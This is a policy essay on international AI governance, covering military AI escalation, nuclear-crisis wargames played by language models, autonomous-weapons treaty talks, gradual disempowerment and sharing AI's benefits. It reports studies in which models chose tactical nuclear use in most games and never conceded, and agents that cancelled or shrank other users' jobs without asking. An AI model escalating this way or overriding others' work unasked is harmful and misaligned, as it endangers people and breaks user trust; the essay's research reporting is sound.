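A government may use force more readily when none of its soldiers can die. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, a country it was not at war with, and almost certainly would not have sent pilots or troops as often. Crewless weapons can also make it easier to back down. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Cheap robotic forces might therefore bring more small attacks but fewer that grow into wars, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

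Alignment would remove some of the danger of military AI, but not all of it. If every system does what its operators intend, no drone swarm starts a battle on its own initiative, and no planning system hides its real purpose from the generals. Unreliable AI causes many of the "flash war" scenarios, in which machines on both sides escalate before anyone can step in. But two obedient systems could also escalate this way if each government had ordered its own to answer any attack at once. An obedient system can also misread a blurred image and fire, and the state it fires on has no way of knowing that the attack was a mistake.

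### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. By AGI she means AI that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. In 2025 she estimated that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and argued that a faster arrival could be safer if governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the computing power in use. Leaders could then use AGI to work out how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly suggests using AI to map how a crisis might escalate. Kreps hopes that if several governments ran such simulations under shared protocols, their forecasts would start to agree.

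Brundage considers the speed of AI development dangerous in itself. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He argues that developers in a race take less care over safety. Some companies used to hold back a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

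Brundage expects substantial harm from malicious use and social disruption even if users control their systems perfectly, though skipping tests for hard-to-control AI would matter less if alignment is easy. He also thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A developer that neglects security to save time may lose its lead to the rival it was racing, even if its model is well aligned.

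Kreps's argument has a different weakness: it depends on openness, which racing discourages. She admits that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may end up worse off. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings suggest that companies already think this way. Fast progress also makes intelligence about rivals go out of date sooner. A six-month-old estimate of a rival's capability is too low by a factor of about 1.4 if that capability doubles every year, and by a factor of four if it doubles every three months. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period, but it could leave states less certain of their rivals' capabilities during it.

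Kreps and Brundage disagree less about remedies. Kreps wants governments to track computing power, audit hardware and monitor the energy use of data centres. Brundage wants states worldwide to adopt and verify rigorous safety and security standards. Each state would gain from seeing what its rival is doing but would rather keep its own activities hidden, so a promise of openness is unlikely to last unless it binds both sides and each can check that the other is complying.

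### What the wargames measure

Several researchers have simulated crises with AI models acting as leaders. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. They chose from 30 options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

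Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, at first saw much less escalation than Payne did. Their AI players, two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and repeatedly found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't tell which change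 explains the difference from Payne's results.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, suggests that the models have no settled policy. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, though they chose actual use in less than 2 per cent. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the prompt and, as Jensen and colleagues report, found that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in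 English.

All of these games measure how models behave. The results should worry any government that asks such models for advice, but they are poor evidence about whether two governments in full control of their AI would go to war. League and Dawson's result comes closest to the case of obedient AI. If it holds up in larger trials, the players escalated because someone had told them to win, and the problem would be that instruction.

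Games with human players are rarer. In November 2025 the National Security Institute had NATO defence attachés play an Arctic crisis against an AI adversary, but according to its report, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the aim was to test whether AI could imitate a state, not to judge the attachés' decisions. *Human vs. Machine* compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but this too is mainly evidence about models.

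The CSIS study is more relevant to what states have reason to do. In early 2023, it recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups faced the same crisis with a nuclear rival, but only one knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces. The groups' opening moves did not differ significantly. The players who lacked this information worried more about the rival's AI and responded with more diplomacy.

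This is mildly reassuring, since uncertainty about AI did not lead experienced people to use force. But a game with 29 players could detect only a large effect. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves, so the game could not show how two frightened governments would react to each other. The case that controllable AI makes crises less stable still rests mainly on reasoning and Cold War experience.

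### What states have agreed so far

States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes a ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

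By the autumn of 2026, a treaty on autonomous weapons looked fairly close. *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate binding rules. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft mandate for thirty days of negotiation over two years to produce the text of a protocol. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the review conference in Geneva in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

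The conference ended on 21 November with much less. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The convention works by consensus, so their objections were enough to weaken it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement.

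After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

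In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said this in a television interview and quoted no agreed wording. His description is loose enough that an officer who approves a machine's list of two hundred targets in ten seconds would count as "involved", and each government can decide for itself which operations are "major".

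### When a pledge is enough

A political pledge can hold if states gain less from building while others hold back than from mutual restraint. It also helps if a state can survive being cheated for a while, because it then has less reason to cheat first as a precaution.

Human control over nuclear weapons comes close to meeting these conditions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised it in some form, all except Israel and North Korea. Few leaders want to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. A state might want a system that retaliates automatically if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. But the system would deter an attack only if the rival knew about it, so the state would gain little by breaking its pledge secretly.

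A treaty could not do much more, because no outsider can verify the promise. An inspector who understood a country's nuclear command software well enough to confirm that the country was keeping the promise would also know how to disable the software. Legal force could still make the promise harder for a later government to drop. Even with better enforcement, the existing pledges would leave a gap because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach the person who decides. States could reduce that danger by giving the person more time, for instance by promising not to launch on a warning alone, though nobody could verify that promise either.

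Notifying a rival of incidents is mostly in a state's own interest. Payne's games sometimes randomly replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way. A government in that position would badly want its rival to believe that the escalation was accidental. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. This was an early example of the confidence-building measures that Fujimoto and Benz favour.

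States may not answer a call in a crisis, even when talking would serve their interests. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A binding rule could require each side to answer within an hour and to say which system was involved, what its orders were and whether it had stopped. The calling state would know immediately if no answer came, and it could check the report against its own sensor data, although it would not learn of incidents that only the other side had noticed. The rule would place little burden on either state, and a state that wanted to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident would have to supply details that might expose the lie.

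Pledges are least likely to hold when they limit autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has an advantage in battle. An army can add this ability with a software update, so inspecting a drone one day doesn't show what it will do the next. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to see a state's secrets. They propose that leading states and companies enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might accept this to win government contracts, but a country at war would have little reason to label its weapons honestly.

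A treaty could restrict the use of AI weapons instead of their possession, as the Geneva Protocol did with poison gas. It could, for example, prohibit autonomous attacks on people and require armies to keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike. After a suspicious attack, investigators could examine the wreckage and demand the records, and refusing to produce them would be a breach. States could also limit features that are visible from outside, such as the range or explosive load of small drones. These measures would not catch every violation, but they would give commanders a reason to fear prosecution.

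The states that want such a treaty could write it without the large arms producers. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s, when they left the same convention, which requires consensus, and finished the Mine Ban Treaty in about a year. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would bind many countries that buy the weapons but few of those that build the best ones. It would also do little for a country that faces an army outside the treaty, as Finland did when it decided it needed mines again.

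## Competitive pressure to hand decisions to aligned AI

Banks, like armies, can lose by deciding slowly. A bank whose AI approves business loans in a minute will take customers from one whose staff need a week, and the slower bank has to copy its rival or shrink. If the same thing happens in most companies and ministries, people may end up with little say over how their society runs, even if every AI system does what its operators want and nobody seizes power or chooses this outcome.

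As a reason for binding rules, the argument goes like this:

1. A firm or state that lets AI decide works faster and more cheaply than one that keeps people in charge.
2. Those that keep people in charge fall behind, so they copy their rivals or drop out.
3. Institutions then depend less on people's work, taxes and consent, and have less reason to serve them.
4. The competition crosses borders, so a state that tries to stop this alone falls behind too.
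5. So states need common, binding limits on what they and their firms hand over.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems could run without human work and thought.

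Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other jobs. But AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, and employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which speeds up the change. In the milder outcome, people stay well off through shares or state payments but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

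Ideologies that ruined their believers have tended to disappear with them, which has been a crude safeguard for culture. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a harmful ideology could spread even if its human followers were doing badly.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state, which would need them less, to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can more easily ignore their citizens. An automated state would also be easier for a small group to seize, but this argument doesn't depend on a plot.

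Using one of these systems to correct the others could create a new problem. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay an income to everyone who had lost a job. That would relieve poverty, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

The earlier essay *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar future. AI gets very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, while people gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they actually want. States that try to slow this down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano attributes this outcome to a failure to align AI with its operators' intentions, so someone who expects alignment to be easy can dismiss it.

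In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch mainly argues that stopping one company would change little, because competition would give another a reason to take the same step. But his companies pursue opaque objectives that nobody fully chose, which sounds a lot like misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that people could lose influence even while each AI system follows the goals it was given, so their version is the one that matters if alignment is easy.

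### Five competitors

Suppose five countries compete, and each can hand its main economic decisions to AI. Doing so brings that country a benefit of 2. It also costs each of the five 1, including the country itself, because people everywhere lose some of their bargaining power. The results for any one country are:

| Number of the other four that hand over | If it holds back | If it hands over |
|---|---|---|
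| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | −3 |

Whatever the others do, a country is 1 better off if it hands decisions to AI. So all five do it, and each gets a benefit of 2 but bears costs of 5, which leaves it 3 worse off than if none of them had.

Under a binding rule with a penalty of 2, a country that hands over decisions while the others obey gets −1 instead of 1, so it does better by holding back and getting 0. A country can't achieve this with a domestic rule alone. If it forbids the handover and the other four go ahead, it gets −4 and they get −2 each, compared with −3 each if all five hand over. If three countries held back together, they would get −2 each, which beats −3, but the two outsiders would get 0. A treaty that took effect only when all five had joined would remove the temptation to stay out, because each country would get 0 if all joined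 and −3 if any stayed out.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the harm spreads evenly. Each handover does 5 of harm in total. If more than 2 of that fell on the country responsible, it would choose not to hand over the decision, even without a treaty. So the case for an international rule depends on how much of the harm falls on other countries. A fully automated factory can put foreign workers out of work, but when a government replaces its own tax inspectors with AI, most of the harm is probably domestic.

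### What the labour share shows

If institutions were starting to need people less, workers' share of income should fall, and in the United States it has. It reached a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), having stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

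Most of the fall in US workers' share of national income came before AI could have caused it. The share was 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline reflects automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income (*American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, International Business Times, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but warned that this could change quickly.

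The labour share is also the wrong measure for this argument, because it divides income between workers and owners, who are all people. A falling share is evidence that some people are losing out to others, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that people as a whole are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital.

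### Whether AI advisers would prevent it

Davidson (2025) objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI is aligned, everyone in charge of a company or a country can have an honest and very capable adviser, which would warn them that they were about to lose control and help them strike a deal. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose their power if their advisers were truthful, because so few people, dealing with one another repeatedly, would have every reason to coordinate and could do so more easily. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

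Competitive pressure may also be weaker than the argument implies. An owner can let AI make every daily decision and still keep the right to replace it and to spend the profits. Keeping that right might cost a firm almost nothing, in which case it would not fall behind.

In the five-country example, a warning alone changes nothing, because each government already knows the payoffs in the table and still does better by handing over decisions. A promise to hold back might well survive if the five face the same choice every year and all would hand over once anyone did. Holding back is then worthwhile as long as next year's result counts at least a quarter as much as this year's. But if a handover could stay hidden for ten years, next year's result would have to count about 87 per cent as much. Good advisers make an agreement easier to reach, but governments would still need some way to check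 who was keeping it.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports an early experiment on how AI systems bargain for different people. The experiment compared one AI agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in which people shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The teams did worse in all four settings. In the setting where researchers shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not.

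Ruthless competition was not the main cause. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. In group food orders and bookings, someone had nearly always sent the key request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent often had not received it before acting. Some models did cancel or shrink other people's jobs without asking, but oddly, the group usually scored higher when they did.

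Common procedures fixed much of this. In the clinic, shared instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. So the experiment is mild evidence that separate agents, each working for its own user, need common rules to get a good joint result. It provides little evidence on whether future advisers could negotiate a treaty, and it didn't measure loss of human influence.

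Relying on advisers can itself reduce people's influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person whose adviser gains influence each time the person follows its advice. It defines the person's power as what they can still guarantee no matter what the adviser tells them, so they can lose power without feeling any loss. A benevolent adviser does count in the person's favor in the model, and with aligned AI this benefit could be large.

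Davidson's objection is strong against the prediction that everybody loses power, but it offers much less reassurance to people outside the few dozen, such as a clerk in Manila who has lost their job while some shareholders in California are still in charge. He accepts that citizens could lose influence to owners and officials without anyone attempting a coup, and that can happen even if AI is perfectly obedient.

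### Whether people would want it

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned system might run a hospital or a budget much better. Refusing its help could be a grave mistake. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and that few people now regret it.

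But the aristocracy lost power to other people, whereas if people lose influence to obedient AI, nobody gains it. Davidson's point is harder to answer. Many people would happily let AI do their taxes or choose their medicine, and a rule that stopped them would need a very good reason. But people can want that help and still want to be able to stop using it. Unlike a patient who can change doctors, a country may be unable to replace the system that runs its courts and welfare payments if no officials remember how to do the work. This suggests that a rule should protect the ability to take decisions back and leave most delegation alone.

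### Whether national politics has time

Davidson's remaining objection is that this change would take years, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might be over before anyone could respond. People could therefore study the change as it happened and use AI to help them fix it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption common in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. An economy that served its customers and workers badly enough might become unable to pay for better AI.

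Slow changes can be hard to notice, however. Fujimoto and Benz, writing about armies, warn that people might not detect small losses of human control until they had already ceded their authority.

The history of working hours offers some support for both sides. In 1919 the new International Labour Organization adopted a convention limiting industrial workers to 48 hours a week, partly because countries with humane laws feared that others would undercut them. Britain, Germany and the United States never ratified it, but working hours fell in all three. So national politics can overcome competitive pressure without a binding treaty. But workers won shorter hours by voting and striking, and both may lose their force once governments and employers depend less on workers. National politics probably has time to act if it does so while people still have this leverage.

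### What a rule could require

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more money it costs them.

A treaty could list public functions in which a person must take the final decision, such as passing laws, sentencing criminals and deporting migrants. Anyone can check whether a judge signed a ruling, but not whether the judge thought about it. A judge who signs 400 rulings in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, so publishing the number of cases per official would reveal the worst rubber-stamping. National auditors could also mix fictitious drafts containing deliberate errors in with the AI's real ones and report how many of the errors officials caught.

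Another rule could ban AI systems from owning property, sitting on company boards or holding public office. It would disrupt almost nothing today, since the law generally reserves these roles for people and companies, and public registers would reveal open breaches. But a company could evade the rule by paying someone to sign whatever the AI decided. The rule would also leave most of the problem unaddressed, because competition pushes firms to let AI make decisions but gives them little reason to let it own anything.

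The rules that are easiest to check are the ones for which states least need a treaty. A country loses hardly any trade by keeping human judges, and the European Union already gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. Competitive pressure is strongest in private business, where a rule requiring human decisions would sacrifice the most wealth and inspectors would have to examine how thousands of firms make decisions. On present evidence, a broad treaty requiring human decisions in business would not do more good than harm.

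A duty to measure how much AI is taking over from people is easier to defend. States could agree to publish comparable figures on how many court rulings, benefit decisions and large investments AI makes without human review, and on how much income goes to firms with hardly any staff. Governments could distort the figures slightly, but company accounts and court records would make large lies difficult. Each country could then see whether its rivals were pulling ahead by handing decisions to AI, or whether countries were handing them over mainly for fear of falling behind.

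## Sharing the benefits, as a bargain and as a duty

If more of the world's income goes to companies with hardly any staff, most of that income will end up in the few countries where those companies are based. Kenya can tax what its residents spend on AI, but not the profits of a data centre in Texas. Two arguments support a treaty that would make the leading countries share their gains. The first is that sharing can be part of a bargain, in which countries without frontier AI accept limits on what they build in return for access to AI. The second is that the leading countries have a duty to share with the rest of the world, regardless of what they get in return.

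The two arguments favour different countries. A bargain gives the most to states that could cause trouble by staying out, while a duty gives the most to the poorest people. Malawi would therefore receive more than South Korea under a duty because it is much poorer, but less under a bargain because it could cause far less trouble by staying out.

### Access in return for restraint

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

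Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Article IV, which promises cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, probably explains little of this restraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fund for technical help, which pays for things like radiotherapy and pest control, relies on voluntary contributions and has had a target of a little over €90 million a year. Many governments had better reasons to do without nuclear weapons, such as an ally's protection.

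The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that payment can bring in reluctant states. China and India did not sign in 1987. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid in roughly $5 billion, and governments agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Rich and poor countries have equal seats on the committee that runs the fund, and neither group can outvote the other. Developing countries largely met their 2010 deadline to stop making and using CFCs.

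*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things that those leading in AI could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. It suggests that access could depend on joining a safety agreement, because a state might otherwise stay out to protect its own AI industry.

### What the access has to be worth

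Suppose a state expects a benefit of 10 from an unrestricted AI programme and 6 from one that follows the treaty's rules. It loses 4 by joining, so it will join only if access to the leaders' AI is worth at least 4 to it.

The state also needs a reason to keep the rules afterwards. Call the value of access *a*, and let *d* be the chance that the other parties catch a cheat and withdraw its access. An honest member gets 6 + *a*. A member that secretly runs an unrestricted programme expects 10 + (1 − *d*)*a*. Honesty therefore pays when:

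*d* × *a* ≥ 4

If the others are certain to catch cheating, access worth 4 is enough. If they have an even chance, it has to be worth 8. And if they can't withdraw the access, the state gains 4 by cheating however generous the offer was. So it matters a lot what the leaders share:

| What the leaders share | Can they withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments only | Very little |
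| A model that runs on the supplier's computers | Yes, immediately | Somewhat, but the supplier can block requests and ban users |
| Chips for a regional data centre | Partly, by ending repairs and replacements | Yes, unless someone checks what runs on them |
| Model weights | No | Yes, and permanently |

AI suits this sort of bargain in that it can cost much less to supply than it is worth to the recipient. A dollar of aid costs the donor a dollar, but an AI service worth $8 to a country without frontier AI might cost its supplier only $1. The supplier then gains from the deal if it values the other country's restraint at more than $1.

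A bigger difficulty is that countries may already be able to buy the reward. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 the main American chatbots were available in most countries. Nobody will give up an AI programme for something that anyone can buy for $20 a month. The leaders would have to offer something scarcer, such as guaranteed computing power or early access to models not released to the public.

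An agreement could also make staying out less attractive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme that would require states to restrict trade in AI products with states that lacked a safety certificate, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. If lost trade cut the value of an unrestricted programme from 10 to 7, access worth 1 would be enough to make joining worthwhile.

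However, leading states can abuse the power to withdraw access, as can any supplier of AI that another country depends on. An independent body should therefore decide whether a state has cheated. Dennis and colleagues count coercion among the main dangers of sharing. They also cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes a race more likely, because it brings a lagging state close enough to think it can win. Sharing money or finished applications is less likely to have that effect.

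*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues, from the American government's point of view, that offering other states a share of AI's benefits can secure agreements that help every state that joins. That is a sound reason for a leading AI country to share, but it depends on the other reasons for binding rules, because trading benefits for restraint makes sense only if the restraint is worth having. For example, if countries need a common rule against AI help with biological weapons, a bargain can get more of them to accept it.

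### What the leaders might owe

The case for a duty doesn't depend on getting anything in return. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are fair only if they benefit its worst-off members. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that the same principle should apply to the whole world, because nobody deserves to be born in Norway instead of Niger, and because trade and investment have joined countries into one system of cooperation. This view is called cosmopolitanism. AI fits Beitz's description of international cooperation quite well, since developers train their models on writing from many countries and buy chips that depend on suppliers in several more.

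Thomas Pogge starts from the duty not to harm people, which is harder to deny. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argued that rich states impose rules on trade, lending and patents that foreseeably keep many people poor, when they could adopt better ones. On his view, a rich state that helped write such rules owes compensation as well as charity. He proposed a levy on the use of natural resources that would raise about 1 per cent of world output for the poorest. A similar argument about AI would have to show that rules such as patents or export controls keep poor countries from benefiting.

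Rawls himself rejected the cosmopolitan conclusion. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be unfair to tax it for the benefit of the second. In his view, richer countries should help poorer ones only until the poorer ones can support decent institutions of their own. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel limited the duty for a different reason. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so it has to justify the resulting inequalities to them. No world government rules everyone in this way, so Nagel concluded that people in different countries owe one another humanitarian help and respect for basic rights, but not equality.

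Rawls's example is a poor match for AI, because hardly any poor country chose leisure over building frontier models. Nagel's argument is harder to dismiss. But Rawls and Nagel both accept some duty to people in desperate need, and Dennis and colleagues put the number in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. A cosmopolitan and a follower of Nagel could both support cheap AI diagnosis for villages with no doctor. They would disagree about whether California should keep sharing its profits once everyone's basic needs were met.

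In a footnote, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions an argument that avoids this dispute: everyone bears some of the risk from AI development, so everyone should share the benefits. If a company's model makes a pandemic slightly more likely in Malawi, then whatever Malawians think about equality, they have a complaint against those who profit from the model. The argument holds even if AI is obedient, since misuse is enough to create the risk. However, it supports compensation only in proportion to the risk, and most people would rather have the risk reduced.

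### When sharing benefits everyone

AI could produce some global public goods, such as the published design of a malaria vaccine. Chips and chatbot accounts are not public goods, because their suppliers can withhold them.

Suppose an AI research programme costs 10 and its results would be worth 3 to each of six countries. No country will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 18. If they agree to pay about 1.7 each, all of them are better off. This argument holds whether or not rich countries owe poor ones anything, but it supports paying for particular results, not a general transfer of wealth.

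*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI for people whom companies neglect. In a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, scientists applied the phrase "global public good" to AI safety, not to AI's benefits.

### From a duty to a law

The best reason for a treaty requiring rich countries to share the benefits of AI is that they have fallen short on voluntary aid. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set them a target of 0.7 per cent of national income. In 2024 they gave an average of about 0.33 per cent, and only four of the main donors reached the target. The following year the United States closed its aid agency. A moral duty to share would not justify a treaty on its own, because many moral duties should not be law and rich countries can already give aid without a treaty.

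A government cannot sensibly build a health service on foreign funding that might end after an election in the donor country. Donors also find it easier to pay when they know that others will. And if Pogge is right that poor countries have a claim to compensation, that claim should not depend on the goodwill of the states that owe it. Refusing to share clearly harms people abroad if Pogge is right, but not if Rawls is, so their disagreement also affects whether the problem crosses borders.

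Companies could make binding promises to share AI's benefits without a treaty. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) contrasts the passive spread of benefits through markets with deliberate schemes such as the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under this clause, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to the world economy.

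Suppose a company promised 1 per cent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of any profits above that. With world output at $120 trillion, even today's most profitable companies would owe very little. A company that earned 2 per cent of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $250 billion a year, more than all the official aid rich countries gave in 2024.

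The promise has a low expected cost while such profits look unlikely, but a company can cancel a promise made only to itself. OpenAI once capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and gave the non-profit a shareholding instead. A contract with an outside beneficiary would be harder to undo, but it would not bind competitors that had not signed it. A treaty could require every state that hosts such companies to impose the same levy, so that no company could escape it by moving to another member state.

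### Two earlier attempts

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the deep seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". Part XI set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. It also created an international mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms if it couldn't buy an equivalent elsewhere. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign.

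In 1994 states agreed to remove the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on production, excuse governments from funding the Enterprise, and give the main industrial countries more power to block decisions. Most of the holdouts then joined, but the United States still has not. Thirty years later the Authority had no mining royalties to share, because nobody had begun commercial mining under its licences. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed without the Authority's approval.

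The seabed mining regime is a bad precedent for compulsory technology transfer, at least when the countries that have the technology can stay out of the agreement. It also shows the danger of deciding how to divide profits before anyone has made them. But countries have more reason to accept fair terms early, when they don't yet know who will gain the most.

Poor countries had a better bargaining position when pathogen sharing began. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that it could not afford. Four years later states agreed on a non-binding framework under which companies that receive samples sign binding contracts to supply part of their output in a flu pandemic.

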